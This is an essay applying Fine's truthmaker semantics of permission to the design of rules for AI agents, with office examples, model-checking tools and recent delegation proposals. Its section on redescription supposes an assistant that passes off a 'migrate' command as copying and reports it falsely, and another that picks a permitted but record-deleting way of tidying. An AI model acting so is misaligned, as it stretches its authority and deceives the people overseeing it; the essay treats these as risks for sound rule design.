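The press, as Elgin describes it, would be a good example of Deigan's negative claim. It guarantees that a beaker is full of Red, but it contains nothing that exactly makes this true, so Fine's definition misses it.

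For obligation, Deigan's order would be an easy improvement. Fine's clause requires every ideal action to contain an action that complies with A, which is the definition of inexact compliance. We could instead require every ideal action to inexactly comply with A. Under the code {u}, Jack would then have a duty to fill a beaker with Red, and pressing the button would discharge it without our having to find a part that complies.

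The same substitution would make the clause for permission fail. Nine consistent actions in the office example contain copying, and all nine inexactly comply with "copy". Under the code {□, c, s}, only one of them, c itself, is part of an ideal action, so "copy" would not be permitted. A manager could make it permitted only by accepting all nine, including the combined action of copying and deleting, so the inference from P(A) to P(A and B) would be valid again.

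Permission therefore still needs exact compliance, and anyone who starts from the inexact relation has to define the exact one in terms of it. Champollion (2024), in *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics*, reports that it is controversial whether this can be done. The natural suggestion, which Silva attributes to Kratzer, is that an exact truthmaker is a minimal one, meaning that no smaller part of it also makes the sentence true. But exact truthmakers need not be minimal, as Champollion explains.

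Both c and c ⊔ d exactly comply with "copy, or copy and delete", but only c is minimal. If only minimal actions counted, the code {□, c, s} would permit "copy, or copy and delete" without permitting "copy and delete", and free choice would fail. Eve's permission to eat infinitely many apples would also be true no matter what God had forbidden, because there is no minimal way to eat infinitely many. She can always leave out one more apple and still eat infinitely many.

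Even a more elaborate definition would have to use more than an instruction's inexact truthmakers, because "copy" and "copy, or copy and delete" have the same ones. We might apply minimality only to basic instructions and use Fine's clauses for longer ones. This would handle the copying example, but it would not help Eve if "eat infinitely many apples" is basic. The title of Leitgeb (2021), *Exact Truthmaking as Inexact Truthmaking by Minimal Totality Facts*, indicates another definition. A totality fact is the fact that certain things are all the things of some kind.

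Starting from inexact truthmaking and requiring minimality changes little for the indivisible button. No smaller part of the press fills a beaker with Red, so the press is minimal and exactly complies. Permission to fill a beaker with Red therefore again includes the Blue.

### Choosing the basic actions

The verdicts so far depend on which actions we treat as basic, a choice we make before applying any of Fine's clauses. One of Fine's examples has three actions: picking a black card (k₁), picking a red card (k₂), and picking a card. Suppose that only black cards are acceptable, so that the code is {□, k₁}.

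If k₁ and k₂ are the actions that comply with "pick a card", the player may not pick a card, because k₂ is not part of any ideal action. But we could also recognize a further action k, picking a card, which is part of both k₁ and k₂, and say that only k complies. The player may then pick a card, because k is part of k₁. (Convexity now requires adding k to the code.)

On this second description, "pick a black card or pick a red card" is still not permitted, although every card is black or red. The permission to pick a card is now true because it no longer offers a choice of cards. That makes it of little use to a player, since any card the player picks will have a colour. Silva mentions a view of Jago's that goes further, on which a state can make an "or" statement true without making either half true. Picking a card could then also comply with "pick a black card or pick a red card", but the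 clause for "or" would have to change.

Embry raises a related problem for Fine's semantics of "if" sentences about what would have happened. It seems true that if Sue took some of these pills, she would get better, even though she would not get better if she took 25 of them. Fine's condition makes the first claim false because it requires her to get better on every exact way of taking some of the pills, including taking 25. Requiring only one suitable way would be too weak, since it would make both "if it had snowed, I would have gone skiing" and "if it had snowed, I would not have gone skiing" true, the first because of an ordinary snowfall and the second because of a hundred-foot one.

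A doctor who says "you may take some of these pills" faces the same difficulty as the manager who did not want the record on a memory stick. The permission is true only if every complying action involves a safe dose. The doctor probably means a safe dose, but the words "some of these pills" do not specify one.

How finely we divide actions also affects the case of two buttons, A and B, that someone may press together but not singly. Fine, like Kim, answers that pressing A is acceptable and pressing A without B is not. This assumes that pressing A without B has pressing A as a part. If we instead treat "pressing A alone" and "pressing both" as two indivisible actions, each is a way of pressing A. The first is unacceptable, so pressing A is no longer permitted, even though the buttons and the rules are the same.

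### A tool that keeps a copy

A manager tells an assistant, "You may send the record." The office's only sending tool delivers the record to the client and, in the same operation, leaves a copy with the company that runs the tool. Nobody wants that company to have a copy. May the assistant use the tool?

One description treats sending and leaking as separate actions. Let s be sending the record, e leaving an extra copy with the company, and ē not leaving one. Only s complies with "send", and using the tool is s ⊔ e. The other description has a single basic action t, sending by means of this tool, whose only smaller part is □. Then t is the only action that complies with "send". The verdicts depend on the description and the code:

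| Basic actions | Code | Is "send" permitted? | Is using the tool permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and e | {□, s} | yes | only weakly |
| s and e | {ē, s ⊔ ē} | yes | no, not even weakly |
| t | {□, t} | yes | yes |
| t | {t̄} | no | no, not even weakly |

In the first row, "send" is permitted because s is in the code. Using the tool is not permitted in Fine's main sense, because s ⊔ e is not part of □ or s, but it is weakly permitted, because s ⊔ e is compatible with both. An assistant that does only what the code positively allows will not use the tool, whereas one that does anything the code does not exclude will use it.

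The second row closes that gap by adding ē to every ideal action. Sending is still permitted, because s is part of s ⊔ ē, but using the tool conflicts with both ideal actions. The assistant now has a permission it cannot use, because Fine's condition requires only that sending be part of some ideal action, not that the assistant have the means to perform that action. The problem would be worse if sending were required. Under the code {s ⊔ ē}, the assistant must send the record and must not leave an extra copy, but it cannot fulfil both duties with this tool.

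When t is basic, the manager cannot permit sending without also permitting the leak. The code {□, t} permits "send" because t is part of itself, and t is the operation that leaves a copy with the company. To exclude the leak, the manager must remove t from the code, as in the last row, which also removes the permission to send.

Each computation is correct for the description it starts from, but Fine's semantics takes the action space as given, so it does not determine which description is right. Sending the record and leaking it do not count as one action just because this tool always does both, since another tool might send the record without leaking it. Nor can we treat every effect as a separate action, because the assistant would then need a ruling on each entry in the server's log and each flicker of the screen.

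A reasonable policy for rule writers is to separate two effects whenever an affected person could want one and object to the other. The client wants the record and has good reason to object to the company's copy, so s and e should be separate. This may leave the assistant with a permission it cannot use, but the manager can then find out why and decide whether to replace the tool or accept the leak. If t is the basic action, the manager may already have accepted the leak without knowing.

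The policy works only for effects the manager knows about. If only the assistant knows that the tool keeps a copy, the manager's list will contain just "send", and an assistant that wanted to use the tool could treat the list as complete.

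## Constraining an AI agent with such permissions

An AI agent could stretch a permission in three ways. It could derive a further permission, such as permission to copy and delete a record from permission to copy it. It could also use the permission in the worst way available, or redescribe another action so that it seems to comply. Fine's semantics works best against such derivations. Its protection against bad uses depends on how thoroughly someone has examined the options, and its protection against redescription depends on who decides what counts as which action.

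### Deriving further permissions

A valid inference in Fine's semantics never leads from true permissions to a false one. So if an agent starts from true permissions and uses only valid inferences, every way of using the permissions it derives is part of some ideal action. This holds however many steps the agent takes, so a more capable reasoner will derive more permissions but no false ones. If the office's rules instead combined free choice with closure, everything would be permitted, and a more capable reasoner would be more likely to discover this.

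The guarantee applies to one permission at a time, so an agent that may copy a record and may also delete it still has to check its whole course of action against the code. The agent could also ignore the definition of permission, so someone has to train it to follow the code, or put a program between the agent and the file server that refuses commands the code does not allow.

The agent's premises also have to be true. Under free choice, an overly broad permission allows every way of using it, including the bad ones. Such a permission is false in Fine's semantics, but a manager might grant it anyway.

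### Choosing the worst permitted way

Suppose the manager says, "You may tidy the folder." The assistant has to choose one of ten ways to name the files, one of ten ways to group them and one of ten rules for handling duplicates, so it can tidy the folder in 1,000 ways. If it names the files by date, puts them all in a single group and keeps only the newest file of each name, it will delete the client's record. The other 999 combinations are harmless.

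On Fine's condition, this one combination makes the permission false. How much this matters depends on how the assistant chooses. An assistant that picks at random will delete the record once in 1,000 times, which the manager might accept, but one that tries to save storage space might pick the dangerous combination every time, because that combination deletes the most files.

Fine's condition is the right one for the second assistant, but it is hard for the manager to meet, because they have to know that every way of tidying is acceptable before saying that tidying is permitted. Spot checks don't help much. A manager who examines 100 of the 1,000 ways at random has a 90 percent chance of missing the dangerous one, and would need to examine 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A fourth decision with ten options would raise the number of ways to 10,000.

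The manager cannot save work by examining the 30 options separately either. Each option, and each pair of options, is harmless in most combinations. For example, naming files by date and putting them in a single group causes no trouble unless the assistant also keeps only the newest file of each name.

Once the manager has found the dangerous combination, excluding it is easy. Three permissions cover exactly the other 999 ways:

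- Use any names except dates, with any grouping and any rule for duplicates (900 ways).
- Name the files by date, with any grouping except a single group and any rule for duplicates (90 ways).
- Name the files by date in a single group, with any rule for duplicates except keeping only the newest file (9 ways).

The manager could also rule out naming files by date. This rule is simpler to state and check, but it forbids 99 harmless ways of tidying.

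The more natural wording, "You may tidy the folder and not delete the record", does not work. By test 6 it implies "you may tidy the folder", which is false, so it must be false too. One of its complying actions is the fusion of the dangerous way of tidying with not deleting the record. Nobody could perform this fusion, so it is not part of any possible ideal action. Adding a condition with "and" can never make a false permission true. The manager has to narrow the permitted options, or else require the assistant not to delete the record and have it check each complete plan.

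*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for stricter controls on tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than on tasks like drafting an email. Suppose the only rule for duplicates that deletes anything is to keep just the newest file. Then 100 of the 1,000 ways of tidying involve deletion. The manager could examine those 100 and accept the rest, because someone can put the files back.

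Even when a permission is true, the agent can choose a poor way of acting on it. The assistant could, for example, give the files names that nobody else in the office understands. Fine's code separates actions that are part of an ideal action from those that are not, but it does not rank the permitted ways of acting. A manager who wants the assistant to avoid the worse ones has to remove them from the code or give the assistant a separate goal.

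### Redescribing an action

Suppose the assistant may copy the record, and the code is {□, c}. The office's software also has a "migrate" command, which copies a record to a new location and removes the original. To justify using this command, the assistant argues that migrating is a way of copying.

Whether this works depends on what the assistant can change. If it can only add migrating to the actions that comply with "copy", it does not gain permission to migrate. Migrating is not part of □ or c, so "copy" now has an unacceptable way of complying and is no longer permitted. But an assistant that knows the manager's words and not the code could assume that "you may copy the record" is still true and infer that every way of copying is acceptable, including migrating. The inference is valid, but its premise is now false. The assistant could also run the migrate command and report it as c.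 Fine's truth conditions do not reveal the false report, because they apply only to actions that someone has already classified.

Someone other than the agent therefore has to control the code, the list of actions that comply with each basic instruction, and the table that matches each computer command to an action. The table is the hardest to get right, since a command may do more than its name suggests, like the "send" command that also leaked a copy.

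Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, show that a short instruction such as "Notify the customer" might mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. They describe an action by six features: the operation, its object, its content, who performs it, with which tool, and when. Treating actions that differ in any of these features as different would prevent an agent from using one tool under a permission for another, or sending a message when it is only permitted to draft it. But the list does not include side effects, so someone still has to find out which ones each tool has.

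A capable agent may also know of actions that the table omits. It could overwrite the record with blank pages when the manager has thought only of deletion. The safest policy is to refuse any command that the table does not classify, though this will also block harmless ones. Unlike the guarantee about derivations, protection against redescription weakens as the agent becomes more capable than the people who wrote the table.

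### Checking a policy by machine

Much of the remaining work is mechanical, and a program can do it in four steps:

1. List the basic actions and omissions, and record which combinations are impossible.
2. Represent each fusion as a row of bits, one for each basic action. With the order c, s, d, c̄, s̄, d̄, copying is 100000, deleting is 001000 and doing both is 101000. The null action is 000000. To fuse two actions, write 1 wherever either has a 1. One action is part of another if fusing them leaves the second unchanged.
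3. Encode the clauses for "not", "and" and "or", and the truth conditions for permission and obligation.
4. To check a particular policy, enter its code and compute which permissions are true. To test an inference, search for a countermodel, which is a code that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

Checking a particular policy is usually easy. For the folder, the program compares 1,000 ways of tidying with a code of 1,000 ideal actions (the 999 harmless ways and □). This takes at most a million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. The program can then report to the manager that "tidy the folder" is not permitted and identify the way of tidying that rules it out. But someone must first decide which ways are acceptable.

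Searching for countermodels is harder because the program has to consider every possible code. The 30 options for tidying have 2³⁰ fusions, or more than a billion, and any nonempty convex set of these could be a code.

### ModelChecker

The philosopher Benjamin Brast-McKie developed ModelChecker, a program that searches for countermodels in truthmaker semantics. It uses Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints, to rule out countermodels of a size the user chooses (Brast-McKie 2025, *Programmatic Semantics*).

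ModelChecker does not yet seem to have operators for obligation and permission. GitHub's *ModelChecker* page lists 19 operators for its main truthmaker theory, covering notions such as necessity, counterfactual conditionals and relevance. Logos Labs' *The Technology*, a page about the larger project, lists obligation, permission and "free permission" among the optional extensions of the project's formal language, but does not say that ModelChecker implements them.

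Users can define their own operators. To define Fine's permission, they would have to add a code to each model, require it to be nonempty and convex, and encode Fine's truth condition. They would also have to change the clause for "or", because the program uses the broader clause, according to Socket's *model-checker* page. Under that clause, permission to copy or send the record would also cover doing both.

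The number of states doubles with each basic action. The package defaults to three basic actions, which give eight states, and the office example needs six, which give 64. Ten operations and their omissions would make 20 basic actions and 2²⁰ states, or about a million. SkillsMP's *ModelChecker Research Skill*, a copy of instructions from the project, advises users to reduce the number of basic actions when the solver runs out of time.

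Finding no small countermodel is evidence that an inference is valid, but not proof, because the smallest countermodel may be larger than the search's size limit. Suppose the assistant can copy, send, print and archive a record, but the server allows only three operations on each record. The assistant may then do any three of these things but not all four, so permission for every group of three does not imply permission for all four.

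However, this inference has no countermodel if the space has only three basic actions. The fusion of the four complying actions, one for each instruction, then contains at most three basic actions, so three or fewer of the complying actions are enough to produce it, and the premises already permit that. A search limited to three basic actions would therefore wrongly suggest that the inference is valid, while a search with four could find the countermodel.

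Such a search would amount to a proof if we had a proven limit on the size of countermodels. For the office, a limit follows from Fine's truth conditions, provided that exactly one action complies with each basic instruction and exactly one contravenes it. Suppose that some code in a much larger action space refutes an inference about permissions and obligations to copy, send and delete. For each ideal action in that code, we record which of c, s, d, c̄, s̄ and d̄ are parts of it. Each record is a row of six bits, and the records form a new code once we add any actions that convexity requires. Every complying action is a fusion of some of the six, so it was part of an old ideal action exactly when it is part of the corresponding new one. No permission or obligation changes its truth value, so the new code refutes the inference too. Therefore, if a complete search of the codes drawn from the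 64 fusions finds no countermodel, larger action spaces contain none either.

### A solver for possible-worlds logics

*SMT-Based Automated Reasoning for Åqvist's Deontic Logics* (Köll 2025), a thesis at TU Wien, uses a limit of this kind. Köll's tool also runs on Z3, but covers four logics based on the work of Lennart Åqvist. In these logics, A is obligatory given B if A is true in all the best worlds where B is true. Dmitry Rozplokhas had proved that any invalid formula in these logics has a countermodel of size at most polynomial in the formula's length. So if the tool finds no countermodel within the limit, the formula is valid.

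On invalid formulas, the tool ran up to 25 times faster than an earlier approach by Xavier Parent and Christoph Benzmüller, which covers only one of the four logics. Simplifying formulas before solving them reduced their size by 77 percent and made the solver 1.71 times as fast.

A rule writer would want this kind of tool, but the logics do not solve the assistant's problem. Like standard deontic logic, they define permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, so they fail tests 1 and 2. For now, a rule writer can choose between a mature solver for these logics and a general truthmaker tool that needs a permission operator.

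### Delegation envelopes and lists of permissions

Some recent proposals for AI agents also aim to specify in advance what an agent may do, but they do not use truthmaker semantics. Armesto and Kolb define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an institution has authorized in advance. An action is in the envelope if it serves the right task, relies on acceptable evidence, follows an approved procedure and falls within the agent's authority. The agent may act alone inside the envelope and must ask at its edge. Outside the envelope, the agent must either refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

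In the paper's main example, an employee's meeting has moved and an AI agent has to rebook the trip. The agent may hold a new fare if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is no more than 200. It may also draft a notification, but it needs approval to alter an international trip. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment.

An envelope, like the sphere of permissions in Anglberger and colleagues' account, is a set of acceptable actions. But Armesto and Kolb test the particular action that the agent proposes, and do not say when a general permission such as "you may tidy the folder" is true. Someone therefore has to examine only the way of tidying the agent has chosen, and the manager does not have to examine all 1,000 in advance. However, safety then depends on recognizing the danger when the agent proposes the action. In one version, an action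 must be likely enough to meet all four conditions, and the required probability rises with the action's severity. An agent that does not notice that two files will have the same name could assign the dangerous way of tidying a low severity and a high probability of meeting the conditions.

Armesto and Kolb also discuss combinations of actions. A user might have permission to draft a payment instruction and permission to approve a payment, while the institution forbids the same person to do both in one transaction. Test 5 should fail here too. A workflow that a supervisor has approved may also authorize steps that the agent could not take outside it. This conflicts with test 6, and it suits the task of moving a record, where deletion is acceptable only as part of the move.

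They propose measuring how stable an envelope is under small changes to the rules, including changes that preserve their meaning. The score is 1 minus the average share of actions that are in only one of the two envelopes. For example, if a paraphrase adds one action to an envelope of nine equally weighted actions, the score is 0.9. This would be a useful test for language models, which may respond differently to different wordings. But the tester has to choose the paraphrases carefully, because an agent is right to treat some logically equivalent rules differently, such as "copy" and "copy, or copy and delete".

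Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem in longer chains of delegation, where small misunderstandings can spread if each agent carries out its instructions without question. Fine's condition for permission to pass from one instruction to another can be used to check each link. It requires every action that complies with the new instruction to be part of an action that complies with the old one. If every link passes, the last permission goes no further than the first.

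In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (2025), Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues start from a finite list of explicit permissions and ask what else an agent may do if it may act only with explicit or implicit permission. They illustrate the approach with robots and give a procedure for automated reasoning. Explicit permissions depend on exact wording, so a list that includes "copy" need not include "copy or copy". This blocks every derivation of one explicit permission from another, including harmless ones.

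Implicit permissions allow much more. One possible situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other satisfies. An action is implicitly permitted if it occurs in at least one of the best situations. Suppose "copy the record" is the only item on the list. Every situation in which the assistant copies the record is then among the best, including one where it also deletes the record, so deletion is implicitly permitted. As with Fine's weak permission, the manager has to anticipate this danger. Adding "do not delete the record" to the list prevents it, because the best situations are then those where the assistant copies the record without deleting it.

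### Language models and plain words

Most AI agents run on language models, which read permissions in ordinary language. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on whether one statement about duties or permissions follows from another. The models mostly accepted free choice, but they also tended to accept Ross's inference, from "you may do A" to "you may do A or B". Without worked examples, GPT-4o rejected Ross's inference in 40 percent of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 10 percent. Both rejected it every time after seeing one example of each pattern, though they may just have matched new problems to the examples. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with models that lack this training. The reasoning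 models accepted free choice in 36.3 percent of cases, compared with 80.0 percent for the other models when asked to reason step by step and 95.0 percent when asked only for an answer. The reasoning models rejected Ross's inference in 12.5 percent of cases, and the other models rejected it in 50.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 3.3 percent without, but some of the remaining answers were "undetermined" instead of acceptances. All these models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and neither benchmark tested whether models infer permission to do A and B from permission to do A.

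No published experiment seems to have tested truthmaker permissions on an AI system. *Fine-Grained Logics for Normative Reasoning*, a project description on researchportal.be, proposes truthmaker logics of obligation and permission that would be useful to "real-world agents", but mentions no such test. An experiment could give the same agent the same office tasks under three conditions: permissions in plain words, a list of prohibitions, and a program that checks each plan against a code of conduct. Researchers would need to count the records the agent wrongly deletes and the harmless actions that the rules prevent.
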